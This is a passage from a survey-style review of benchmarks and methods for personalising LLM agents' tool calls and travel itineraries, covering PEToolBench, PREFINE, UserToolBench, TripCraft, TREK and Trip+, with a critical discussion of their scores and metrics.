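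To create a user, the researchers picked one tool from a group as the user's favourite. They then looked in other groups for tools whose other attributes were most similar to the favourite's, and added those to the user's preferred set. A user who likes Google Scholar, for instance, might prefer a general search tool that works well with it. GPT-4o mini turned these preferences into a history of past requests and tool calls, in one of three forms:

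- A *preferred-only* history contains only tools that the user likes.
- A *rated* history also contains tools that the user doesn't like, and marks each past call as "liked" or "disliked".
- A *chronological* history has no ratings. The user's tastes have changed, so the later calls show the preferred tools and the earlier ones don't.

The agent then gets a new request and ten candidate tools. The right one is a preferred tool that does not appear in the history. *Tool accuracy* is the percentage of requests where the agent chooses this tool, and *parameter accuracy* is the percentage where it supplies the right inputs.

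| Model | Tool: preferred-only | Tool: rated | Tool: chronological | Tool: all | Parameters: all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.7 | 45.7 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.8 | 38.4 | 31.2 | 40.5 | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.1 | 26.9 | 26.6 | 33.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.3 | 15.4 | 14.1 | 19.9 | 61.3 |
| Vicuna 7B | 25.5 | 10.8 | 12.7 | 16.3 | 52.7 |
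| PEToolLLaMA (trained for the task) | 74.3 | 78.4 | 80.8 | 77.8 | 89.6 |

Parameter accuracy is higher partly because, in the benchmark, tools in the same group take the same inputs, so an agent can choose the wrong tool and still fill in its parameters correctly.

The untrained models usually chose the right kind of tool. With chronological histories, GPT-4o chose a tool that couldn't do the job in 6.6% of cases, and one that could do it but wasn't the user's favourite in 57.3%. These models chose better with no history than with a chronological one, but preferred-only histories did help them.

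### Learning the user or learning the rule

PEToolLLaMA is Llama 3.1 8B after two rounds of training. In the first, the model learned to reproduce the correct tool calls in 9,000 examples. In the second, it learned from pairs of calls, one to a tool the user preferred and one to a tool the user didn't like. Most of the improvement came from the first round, which raised tool accuracy to 74.3%.

The 3,000 test cases came from the same generator as the training examples. The model may therefore have learned how Xu and colleagues construct a user, which would help little with a real one. The results somewhat support this objection. Untrained models did best with preferred-only histories and much worse with chronological ones, while the trained model did the reverse. An agent that knows the benchmark's convention can learn more from a chronological history, because the early calls show what the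 user dislikes. Real histories don't follow that convention. Ana may have used one map service in March and another in June only because the first wasn't working.

Training also improved skills that don't depend on the user. With preferred-only histories, Llama chose a tool that couldn't do the job 9.3% of the time after training, down from 19.3%. Training could presumably also teach a model the patterns in real histories, if there were enough of them. Xu and colleagues generated their histories because no real ones were available, and they concede that this may make the data less authentic. Huang and colleagues kept six of their 80 users out of the training data entirely, which tests whether a model can cope with new people, but a language model had invented those six as well.

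These results come from models released in 2024 or before. Researchers have since tested much newer models on related tasks, but the tasks differ too much to compare the new scores with GPT-4o's 44%.

Besides the user's taste, the wording of a tool's description can influence which tool an agent chooses. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues edited the text descriptions that models rely on when choosing between tools. Some edits drastically increased how often models used a tool when it had competitors. The company behind a tool normally writes its description, so Ana's agent may choose a booking service because its description is skilfully worded rather than because the service suits her.

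### Keeping count outside the model

One way to make tool choice more dependable is to take most of it away from the language model. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, propose a system of this kind for agents that run on a user's own device. Suppose Ben asks for a cappuccino, and six tools can order one:

1. A language model identifies the subject of the request, which narrows the choice to the six coffee tools.
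2. A small local program looks up which of the six has suited Ben best so far and makes it the default.
3. The language model checks whether Ben named a particular tool. If he asked for a cappuccino from HouseBrew, HouseBrew replaces the default.
4. The agent places the order, and the local program records whether Ben was satisfied.

The simplest local program keeps a success rate for each tool k,

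rate_k = S_k / N_k

where N_k is the number of times the agent has used the tool for this user and S_k is the number of times it was the right choice. An untried tool has a rate of zero. If tool A was right in six of ten attempts, tool B in one of two, and tool C has never had a chance, the program picks A and may never discover that Ben would like C best. Gan and colleagues' other version, a *bandit* algorithm, adds a bonus to each tool's estimate. The bonus is large when there is little evidence about the tool and shrinks as evidence accumulates, so C gets a trial.

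They compared nine methods on 50 simulated users, each making 500 requests that drew on 60 tools. Some users had a single favourite tool for each subject, while others wanted different tools on different days. The table shows the percentage of new requests for which each of the main methods chose correctly, with Qwen3-30B as the language model.

| Method | Single favourite | Mixed habits |
|---|---|---|
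| Model with no history | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Model given the five latest successes | 27.2 | 25.4 |
| Model given the full record | 53.4 | 32.9 |
| Model given the bandit's probabilities | 34.1 | 26.4 |
| Bandit alone | 80.4 | 39.5 |
| Success rates, plus a check for named tools | 82.5 | 41.6 |
| Bandit, plus a check for named tools | 84.3 | 46.2 |

The scores for mixed habits are low partly because no agent could score very well. If Ben wants tool A on 60% of days and gives no hint which days those are, an agent that always picks A will be wrong 40% of the time.

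The fourth row is the most surprising. When users had a single favourite, the probabilities in the prompt pointed to the right tool for 82.7% of combinations of user and subject, yet the agent chose correctly for only 34.1% of requests. The language model mostly didn't follow the statistics it was given, which resembles the gap that Song and colleagues found in IBA-Bench between knowing a preference and acting on it. Gan and colleagues report that their approach also did best with GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so a weak model doesn't explain the result.

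Their test is open to much the same objection as PEToolBench. The simulated users choose tools with fixed probabilities, which a running count estimates well. They also give clear feedback after every choice, but Gan and colleagues acknowledge that real feedback is often rare, late or unreliable. The language model can overrule the default only when the user names a tool. If Ben wants coffee somewhere he can sit down for an hour, the system may still send him to his usual takeaway counter. The bandit uses the words in a request, so it might learn this exception, but only after getting it wrong a few times.

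A count has one further limit. It has nothing to go on when the user asks for something new.

### A parameter the user has never set

Suppose Ana's agent has never booked her a flight. It has searched for restaurants with the price range set to cheap, looked for attractions with the free-entry filter on, and hired her a compact car. Now she asks for a flight to Chicago, and the flight tool has a parameter for travel class. No past call sets that parameter, so neither counting nor searching past calls will produce a value. But the earlier calls were all for low-cost options, which suggests that Ana prefers to spend less and would want economy.

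This is the central example in Yoon, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling*. They argue that earlier tests had largely reduced the problem to a search for a value that was already somewhere in the record. Their benchmark has 4,695 tasks, built on 459 histories that average about 15 sessions each. It divides the tasks by how much evidence the history contains about the missing value:

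- In *recall* tasks, the value appears several times, so the agent can reuse it.
- In *induction* tasks, it appears once. This could be a habit or an accident, so the agent has to look for the same preference in calls to other tools.
- In *transfer* tasks, it never appears, as with Ana's flight.

The benchmark covers five preferences: low cost, high cost, a particular celebrity's films or music, energy-saving settings at home, and booking alone. Some histories also contain calls that contradict the preference, such as a five-star hotel booking for a user who prefers low cost, but supporting calls always outnumber them.

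Yoon and colleagues also propose a method, PREFINE, which stores what the agent knows about the user as a short hypothesis in plain words. It updates the hypothesis after every session:

1. *Propose.* A language model writes a new hypothesis from the old one, the latest session and the tool calls made in it.
2. *Check.* A verifier compares the hypothesis with the user's whole record so far. It asks whether the evidence supports the hypothesis, whether it is pitched at the right level of generality, whether an agent could act on it, and whether it holds over time.
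3. *Revise.* If the hypothesis passes, it becomes the new memory. If it fails, the verifier explains why and the model tries again, up to five times.

After Ana's first session, the model might infer that she likes cheap restaurants, which is true but doesn't help with choosing a flight. Once she has also asked for free attractions, the verifier's feedback can lead the model to a broader preference, such as for low-cost options when she travels. When she later asks for a flight, the agent receives this written preference along with the list of available tools and their parameters, and infers that it should set the class to economy.

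The table shows scores out of 100 for requests that give no other details, such as "Book a flight for my trip". Each score is an average across GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B. Wrong and missing values both lower the score.

| Method | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the prompt | 49.2 | 39.2 | 17.5 |
| Retrieval of relevant passages | 31.4 | 30.4 | 15.2 |
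| Mem0 (stored facts) | 40.8 | 37.3 | 15.7 |
| LangMem (structured profile) | 44.6 | 43.0 | 16.5 |
| A-MEM (linked notes) | 64.0 | 55.6 | 13.4 |
| PREFINE | 77.6 | 71.7 | 32.3 |

A-MEM was much better than the full history at finding values that the record contained, but worse on transfer tasks, where the agent had to infer values that the record didn't contain. Storing and retrieving past events doesn't obviously help an agent connect a free museum with a plane ticket. PREFINE was the only method that improved on the full history in transfer tasks. It raised the transfer score of GPT-5, the strongest model tested, from 21.2 to 39.9, but GPT-5 still got most of these values wrong or left them out.

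The checking step accounts for most of the gain. In a comparison on three of the models, using the full history scored 29.7 on requests of this kind. A version of PREFINE that proposed hypotheses without checking them scored 21.5, and letting it revise them five times without checking lowered the score to 13.4. Apparently, when a model revises its hypotheses without going back to the evidence, they fit the user less well. With checking, five rounds of revision raised the score to 57.9, and ten rounds brought no further improvement.

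To measure how far the rest of a history gets in the way, Yoon and colleagues calculate an interference score:

I = (4C + 0.25U) / (R + 4C + 0.25U)

R is the number of past calls that support the preference, C is the number that compete with it, and U is the number unrelated to it. If Ana's record has six thrifty calls and eight unrelated ones, I is 2/8, or 0.25. Adding one night in a luxury hotel to her record doubles I to 6/12, or 0.5. Every method did worse on the histories with the most interference than on those with the least. PREFINE stayed ahead throughout, but its lead narrowed in transfer tasks.

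PREFINE's lead also narrowed when Yoon and colleagues added seven tools that did not exist when the memories were made. On requests without other details, PREFINE scored 66.7 and LangMem 66.0 with GPT-OSS-20B. With Qwen3-8B, they scored 43.7 and 41.0.

The transfer tasks assume, questionably, that thrift is a single trait. In the benchmark, a user whose calls mostly point to low cost should fly economy, and an agent that picks business class is wrong. But Ana might eat cheaply so that she can afford a comfortable seat on the plane. Yoon and colleagues asked 19 people whether the parameter values express the preferences assigned to them, and agreement on the cost values was 89.7%. This confirms that economy is the thrifty choice of seat, but showing that people who choose cheap restaurants also choose economy would take records of real travellers. A preference for booking alone is even less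 safe to transfer, because the number of passengers depends on the trip. Someone who has made five solo trips may still want two seats on the sixth.

An agent should therefore treat a transferred preference as a first guess and let Ana confirm it before paying.

Yoon and colleagues warn that a company could infer a preference Ana never stated and use it to steer her choices instead of completing her requests. They recommend letting users see and correct the hypothesis. This is practical because the hypothesis adds only about 26 tokens (a token is roughly a short word or part of one) to each request.

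### Both decisions with the profile hidden

In everyday use, an agent has to choose tools, fill in values, put several calls in order and notice when something is missing, all in one conversation. *UserToolBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), introduced in August, tests these skills together. It has ten users, 170 tools and 799 tasks. A model with access to each user's profile wrote the reference answers, and people checked them. The agents under test see only the conversation so far, the new request and the tools.

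The users are closer to real people than those in the other benchmarks. Yin and colleagues took records of real interactions, removed identifying details and had a language model condense the rest into profiles. But the conversations are synthetic, and they may lack the hesitations and changes of subject through which real people often reveal what they want.

The benchmark has two main scores. *Exact accuracy* requires the agent to match the reference answer, including the tools, their order and the values that matter. *Relaxed accuracy* accepts any valid sequence of calls that completes the task. The agent should infer information missing from a request from the user's history, or ask for it if the history doesn't contain it. The table gives percentages for the six general-purpose models. The first three columns show exact accuracy by type of task.

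| Model | One tool | Several tools | Missing information | Exact overall | Relaxed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 70.6 | 38.4 | 39.1 | 49.4 | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 | 42.5 | 72.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.3 | 26.4 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 58.0 | 33.5 | 19.5 | 37.0 | 64.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 34.3 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.2 | 13.5 | 42.2 | 32.0 | 67.7 |

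Three smaller models built for tool use scored between 20.8% and 29.6% on exact accuracy. Among the larger models, GPT-5.4 came last overall but did best when information was missing, so asking at the right time seems largely separate from making the right tool calls.

Yin and colleagues interpret the gap between the last two columns as a failure of personalisation, meaning that the agents can finish the job but don't do it the way this user would want. As evidence, they show that the reference answers differ from user to user, with 95.67% of tool sequences unique given the same set of tools. However, the simulated users also made different requests, and a language model may well write two different plans for the same person, so this variety doesn't isolate the effect of preferences.

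Their own analysis suggests that the failures were only partly about personalization. Across the seven models they examined, 82.1% to 96.5% of failed answers had tool calls missing, out of order or wrongly connected, while 40.9% to 53.5% violated one of the user's constraints. A wrong tool can also reflect a missed preference, so the true share of personal errors may be higher. But some failures had little to do with the user's preferences. In one, the agent needed a web address and skipped the history search that would have found it, a mistake that would have spoiled the task for any user.

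Most tasks also have only one reference answer, so an agent can lose marks for a different plan that the user would have liked equally well. When Yin and colleagues graded how serious the deviations were, very few were slight, but the grading relies on the same assumptions about what the user wanted as the benchmark does. Exact accuracy is therefore probably too strict a measure of fit, and relaxed accuracy hardly measures fit at all.

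A longer history did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5.4's exact accuracy fell from 52.1% in the first third of the interactions to 31.3% in the last third, and Qwen 3.6 Plus fell from 45.9% to 28.6%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 30.4% to 45.2%. More history gives an agent more evidence about the user but also more material irrelevant to the current request, and these models differ widely in how well they separate the two.

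## Travel itineraries made for a particular traveller

Travel has become the main test case for fitting plans to people, and COMPASS, RealTravel and Behavior2Trip all use it. The many decisions in a trip depend on one another. For example, a later flight can rule out a museum, and the choice of museum affects where to have lunch. A program can check much of the resulting plan against timetables and price lists. Travellers' tastes differ widely even when their requests are identical. *LLMs for Human Mobility* (Gao and Wu, 2026), a survey of research on how people move around, lists opening hours, budgets and booking availability as hard constraints on a trip, and cuisine and the amount of walking as soft preferences.

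### What makes an itinerary coherent

Coherence is the property of a plan whose steps fit together in time, place, cost and order. For an itinerary, benchmarks mostly check four things:

- *Real places.* Every flight, hotel, restaurant and attraction matches a record in the database.
- *Possible transfers.* The gap between two stops is at least as long as the journey. If Ana leaves a museum at 12:30 and lunch is 25 minutes away, a 12:40 reservation breaks the plan.
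- *Opening hours.* Each place is open for the whole visit, and the visit is long enough to be worthwhile.
- *Correct sums.* The total counts every price the right number of times. Two rooms for three nights cost six times the nightly price, but three friends in a taxi pay one fare.

A place counts as real if it is in the benchmark's database, even if it does not exist. *TripCraft* (Chaudhuri, Purkar and colleagues, 2025) points out that TravelPlanner, the best-known early benchmark, assigns New York accommodation to 312 different cities.

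### TravelPlanner, from 0.6% to over 90%

TravelPlanner (Xie et al., 2024) has 1,225 requests for trips in the United States but no user profiles. A plan passes if it satisfies eight common-sense constraints, such as not repeating a restaurant, and every hard constraint in the request. There are five kinds of hard constraint, including the budget and the type of room. GPT-4's plans passed 0.6% of the time.

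This kind of scoring is harsh. An agent with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 13 constraints will meet all of them only about 25% of the time.

Scores then rose quickly. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team reached 20.6% by having external programs check each draft and send it back for correction, and that another reached 97% by combining a language model with a planning algorithm. Chaudhuri and colleagues object that both teams left out key constraints, which made the task easier. But later systems have also done well. *TriFlow* (2025) passed 91.1% of the 180 validation tasks with GPT-4o. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026), which used DeepSeek-V3, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B in its experiments, reports 91.67% when the agent had to look up information itself and 94.44% when it was given the information in advance.

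Behavior Forest splits the trip into transport, accommodation, meals and attractions, and plans each part using only the constraints that apply to it. The parts share a budget, so an expensive flight leaves less for the hotel. If the combined plan breaks a constraint, the system records the failed combination and tries again, up to three times.

The models in these systems are old, so most of the improvement comes from the software around them. With the right software, agents can satisfy nearly all of TravelPlanner's constraints. However, TravelPlanner's score depends only on the request and the plan, so the same itinerary would pass for any two travellers who sent the same request.

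### Adding a traveller

*Personal Large Language Model Agents* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2024) added traveller profiles to the benchmark to make TravelPlanner+. A GPT-4-based tool wrote the profiles, with details such as age, income, hobbies, favourite food and pets, and people checked them. Some requests make sense only with the profile. For example, a user who writes that Charlie is coming needs a hotel that accepts dogs, because the profile lists Charlie as the user's dog.

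Each agent planned every trip with and without the user's profile, and a model judge chose the plan that suited the user better. The judge chose the plan made with the profile in up to 74.4% of comparisons on the validation set and up to 87.3% on the test set, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The personal plans were no more workable, though. When Llama 3 8B planned directly from the information supplied, its plans met 31.7% of the hard constraints without a profile and 18.3% with one. Only 1.7% of its plans passed every check without a profile, and 1.2% with one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average for passing every check never exceeded 0.6% with a profile. A personal plan could therefore win the comparison even if it met fewer of the user's requirements.

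Some of the judge's reasons would apply to almost anyone. In one example, it preferred the personal plan because it had more varied food, a longer stay in Orlando and no potentially stressful flight. In another, it cited pet-friendly accommodation, which is a better reason for this user. Llama 3 8B both wrote and judged the plans in these examples.

### A graded score for fit

TripCraft (Chaudhuri et al., 2025) has 1,000 requests covering 140 US cities. Each comes with a *persona*, a short profile giving the type of traveller (laid-back or adventurous), the purpose of the trip, spending habits and favourite surroundings. TripCraft applies the usual pass-or-fail checks and also grades plans on meal times, the length of visits, the distance to public transport, the order of activities and fit to the persona.

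To measure fit, Chaudhuri and colleagues use *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent pieces of text so that related texts get similar lists. An older language model, BERT, produces one for each part of the persona and one for the name of each place in the plan. The score is

S_persona = (1 / MN) Σ_{j=1}^{M} Σ_{i=1}^{N} (p_j · q_i) / (‖p_j‖ ‖q_i‖)

- M is the number of parts in the persona, and N is the number of places in the plan.
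- p_j is the embedding of part j of the persona.
- q_i is the embedding of the name of place i.
- The fraction is the *cosine similarity* of the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

For example, if a persona has two parts, a plan has two places, and the four similarities are 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.5.

Because the formula uses only place names, it can give a steakhouse called The Quiet Garden a high score for a traveller who wants peace and greenery. It also has no term for the number of places in the plan, the length of each visit or the cost, so Ana's persona score could stay the same if the agent doubled the number of stops.

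The results cast further doubt on the measure, because the model that planned worst received the highest persona scores. Phi-4-mini, a small model, scored between 0.52 and 0.53 for persona, depending on trip length and prompt, while GPT-4o scored between 0.46 and 0.51. But none of Phi-4-mini's plans passed every check, and GPT-4o's rarely did (3.5% at best). On three-day trips, Phi-4-mini met only 50% of the common-sense constraints, compared with 78% for GPT-4o.

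TripCraft's measure of visits captures pace better. In the plans that human annotators wrote for three-day trips, the expected number of attractions a day was 1.24 for laid-back travellers and 1.91 for adventurous ones. When Chaudhuri and colleagues put typical values like these in the prompt, along with usual meal times, GPT-4o's score for meal timing on seven-day trips rose from 0.61 to 0.80. But the share of its three-day plans that passed every check fell from 3.5% to 1.7%.

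### Comparison with real itineraries

Another way to judge a plan is to compare it with one that people have sold or followed. For TripTailor, Shen and colleagues collected nearly 4,000 highly rated itineraries from online travel agencies, covering 40 Chinese cities. For each itinerary, a language model then wrote a request that might have led to it, describing the activities, food and pace the traveller wanted without naming the places. The agent plans from this request, and its plan is compared with the real one.

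Two language models compare the plans, each in both orders because model judges often favour a position. A *reward model* also scores how well each itinerary matches the request. Shen and colleagues trained it on pairs of real itineraries with the same cities and length, where one belonged to the request and the other to a similar request. As in the swap test for Ana and Ben, both plans are good but only one belongs to this traveller.

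Working alone, every model reached the standard of the real itineraries in less than 10% of the 703 test cases. The rates were 9.4% for o1-mini, 7.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 7.5% for GPT-4o. Nearly all of GPT-4o's plans (96.6%) used places in the database and left out nothing essential, but only 22.6% met all the checks for sensible planning, such as suitable visit lengths and meal prices. Its routes were also inefficient, with stops about 3.3 times as far apart as those in the real plans. A workflow that imitates the steps of a human planner raised the share of cases in which GPT-4o mini reached the standard of the real itineraries from 1.0% to 16.2%.

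The two kinds of judge differ on which model best fits its plans to the traveller. The language models chose o1-mini's plan over the real one in 23.2% of cases and GPT-4o's in 12.9%. The reward model's figures were almost the reverse, at 12.4% and 22.3%. The real itinerary also has an advantage because the request describes it, so an agent's plan might lose even if the same traveller would have liked it just as much.

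### Bookable plans and unstated needs

*TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires plans that a traveller could book as written and scores them entirely by fixed rules. Its database has 212,530 invented but consistent records for 375 cities. A plan fails if the agent makes up even one hotel. Of the 800 requests, 267 are impossible, and the agent must identify the cause: a place that doesn't exist, a missing flight route or a budget that is too low.

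TREK also checks whether the agent meets needs that the user hasn't spelled out. A request can mention up to three of 13 types of traveller, such as "elderly travelers" or "with children". A table lists the facilities each type needs. For an elderly traveller, the hotel might need a lift, grab bars or a breakfast for special diets. The agent can see each hotel's facilities but not the table.

Qi and colleagues tested 15 models. GPT-5.6 did best, producing a fully correct plan for 46.2% of the possible requests. Kimi K2.5 came second with 17.1%, the median was 6.6%, and Nova Pro got none right. They tested no Claude models because Anthropic's service was unavailable where they worked.

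GPT-5.6's plans were usually coherent. It invented nothing in 94.9% of tasks, and 86.3% of its plans were physically possible. But it missed unstated needs in 53.7% of the tasks that had any. Its next most common failure, impossible transfers, affected 13.3%. Missing unstated needs was one of the two most common failures for each of the 15 models.

Every possible request has a reference plan with a perfect score, and Qi and colleagues conclude from this that any shortfall is the agent's fault. But a perfect plan can exist even if a sensible agent could not work out what the hidden table requires. For example, a photographer's hotel earns credit for scenic rooms, sunrise calls or photography packages, but not for a secure place to store a camera.

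In other ways the rule is too lenient, because a hotel needs only one facility on the list to satisfy it. The list for disabled travellers includes Braille signage, ramps and adapted bathrooms, so an agent could book a wheelchair user into a hotel with Braille signs and no ramp and still get full marks.

### Trip+ and its simulated traveller

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of fit so far. It has 153 conversations with 570 user turns, set in 40 Chinese cities. The agent has 11 tools and sees a profile built from one of 11 templates, such as a slow-paced senior traveller, a student on a budget or a group of friends. The profile may cover who is travelling, their budget, how much they can walk, their preferred pace and what they dislike.

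The conversations follow four patterns. In some, the user's needs change, perhaps because a child joins the trip. In others, the user makes an unclear or contradictory request that the agent must sort out. A third group involves disruptions such as rain or a closure. Another benchmark, TripTide, also focuses on disruptions. The longest conversations combine several of these patterns over five turns.

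At each turn the agent has to choose one of three responses:

- *Plan.* This is the default. The agent writes a complete itinerary, timed to the minute.
- *Ask.* The agent should ask when it can't proceed without the user's decision, for example if the user says "change the restaurant" without indicating which meal.
- *Declare the request impossible.* This is right only if the hard constraints are clear, the search results prove that they conflict, and the user has allowed the agent to say so without first asking what to relax.

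Suppose Ana insists on a particular weekend and a total budget of $600, but the cheapest flight costs $650. The agent should normally ask which requirement she would relax. If she has already said she won't relax either, it should tell her the trip is impossible.

If the agent chooses the wrong response, Chen and colleagues record the error and don't score the quality of its plan. Otherwise, they score the plan in four ways:

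- *Coherence* is the share of yes-or-no checks that the plan passes, averaged over three groups: whether it is complete, whether its places and transport are in the database, and whether its times and sums work.
- *Hard constraints* is the share of the user's explicit requirements that the plan meets.
- *Soft preferences* come from hidden rules based on the profile, each worth 1, 0.5 or 0. A traveller who likes a relaxed pace gets 1 for at most three attractions on the busiest day, 0.5 for four and 0 for five or more. The rules cover comfort and pace, transport, budget and interests.
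- *Simulated traveller* is a score from language models that play the traveller. They go through the final itinerary one activity at a time and rate physical comfort, weather and surroundings, schedule, budget and preferences from 1 to 5.

If s is the average rating, the simulated traveller's score is

S = (s − 1) / 4

so a rating of 1 becomes 0, and 5 becomes 1. Four small models score each plan: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Qwen3.6 27B and GPT-5.4 nano. Chen and colleagues take the median.

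The table also shows how often each agent chose the right response, how many of the user's latest changes it carried out and how many earlier requirements it preserved. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Right response | New changes | Earlier needs | Coherence | Hard constraints | Soft preferences | Simulated traveller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.508 |
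| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.486 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.518 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.509 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.501 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.516 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.513 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.510 |
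| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.476 |
| Hy3 preview | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.487 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.499 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.482 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.505 |
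| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.517 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.514 |
| GLM-4 32B | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.479 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest planner. It scored at least 0.95 on dates, hotels, party size and budget, and a little over 0.8 on requirements about restaurants, transport and attractions. It had more trouble revising a plan. After a disruption, it chose the right response 90% of the time but met only 60% of the new requirements. In the longest conversations, it met 41% of them at the turn where the user's message was ambiguous. More searching didn't reliably help. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 128.5 tool calls per conversation, far more than most models, without consistently better results.

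The plan-quality scores cover only turns where planning was the right response and the agent did plan. Qwen3.6 27B has the best soft-preference score, 0.66, but it chose the right response on only 56% of turns, so its score leaves out many of its failures. Multiplying each model's soft-preference score by its share of right responses gives about 0.37 for Qwen3.6 27B and 0.55 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which puts Gemini ahead. This correction is rough because the right response was sometimes to ask a question.

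### Are 99% of the plans badly paced?

Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans scored 0.90 for hard constraints and 0.64 for soft preferences, but the two scores aren't strictly comparable because the soft-preference rules allow half marks. Almost all (99%) of its valid plans had a problem with pace, such as a crowded schedule, too little rest or tight connections. A plan counted as valid if the agent was right to make one, and some valid plans also broke hard constraints.

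A problem that affects 99% of plans may be mild. In their prompt, Chen and colleagues ask agents to schedule lunch and dinner on every full day of sightseeing, with dinner preferably between 17:00 and 20:00. A traveller who likes a relaxed pace might leave the hotel at 9:00 and return at 20:30, which makes an 11.5-hour day. The rules give full marks only up to 10 hours, so a fairly ordinary holiday would lose marks. The agents were not given these limits, and Chen and colleagues say tourism research guided their choice of topics but not the exact thresholds.

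Besides the 99% figure, the average score for comfort and pace also supports the finding. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans averaged 0.39 on this score, which also covers local transfers and exposure to the weather. That is worse than 0.5, which means mild friction. The exact share of bad plans depends on debatable thresholds, but the evidence that the agent schedules too much for these travellers is fairly strong.

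### Does the simulated traveller separate good plans from bad?

The simulated travellers seem to agree, since they found fatigue in 97% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans. But they scored all 18 models almost the same, between 0.48 and 0.52, which corresponds to average ratings of 2.90 to 3.07 on the five-point scale. Qwen3.6 35B, the worst model for coherence and hard constraints, scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best for both.

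That comparison is less damning than it looks, because Chen and colleagues told the simulated travellers not to judge whether places exist or whether the plan meets hard constraints. A day can therefore still count as restful even if it ends at a hotel that doesn't exist.

The disagreement with the soft-preference scores is harder to explain, because the two measures assess many of the same things. A *rank correlation* is 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation calculated from the published scores is only about 0.2. GPT-5.4 came first with the simulated travellers but 15th of 18 on soft preferences.

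Chen and colleagues offer three checks of the measure's reliability:

- The average rank correlation between pairs of the four judges was 0.652. The Qwen and Gemini judges agreed most, at 0.866.
- Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently several raters score the same things, was 0.833, where 1 is perfect consistency.
- People reviewed the judges' scores and reasons for 1,825 activities in 50 itineraries, and found that 93.0% were consistent with the plan, the profile and the scoring guide.

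The first two checks make it unlikely that the small differences between models are just noise. They don't show that the differences matter to travellers, because the judges could share a mistaken idea of what is tiring. The third check shows that the judges mostly follow the guide. In one error, a judge treated an activity at 9:02 as an early start and gave the schedule a 2.

The narrow range also comes from averaging over many plans. A model that produces some wonderful trips and some miserable ones could get the same average as a model whose trips are all mediocre. The measure might therefore distinguish good plans from bad ones even though it barely separates the models. Researchers could test this by removing the rest breaks from a good itinerary and seeing whether the score falls. They could also score real itineraries like those in TripTailor, since all 18 scores come from plans that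 models wrote. Chen and colleagues accept that a language model can't feel tired, and they call testing with real people a crucial next step.

### Ana's weekend

Suppose an agent applies Trip+'s rules to Ana's weekend in Chicago. It knows that she likes a relaxed pace, can't walk far, is vegetarian and has $600. It proposes this Saturday:

- 9:30: leave the hotel and walk to the Art Institute, arriving at 9:45.
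- 12:15: leave for lunch at a vegetarian café, with a half-hour rest afterwards.
- 14:15 to 16:15: a history museum.
- 16:30 to 17:45: a conservatory.
- 18:00 to 19:00: a vegetarian dinner, then back to the hotel by 19:15.

Every place is open, the walks are short, and the whole weekend costs $585. Saturday also gets full marks for pace because it has three attractions, lasts less than 10 hours, starts after 8:00, ends before 21:00 and includes a rest.

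Yet Ana would spend nearly six hours on her feet in museums and a greenhouse. The rules count attractions and transfers, but not time spent standing. On her past trips, she visited one museum in the morning and rested all afternoon.

A simulated traveller could notice this and give physical comfort the lowest rating, 1. If it rated the other four aspects 4, the average rating would be 3.4 and the score 0.60, higher than the average score of any of the 18 models. Because the ratings are averaged, an exhausting itinerary can still score well if it has other strengths, such as a sensible budget and a good lunch.

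## Disruption: changing the plan without losing the user's preferences
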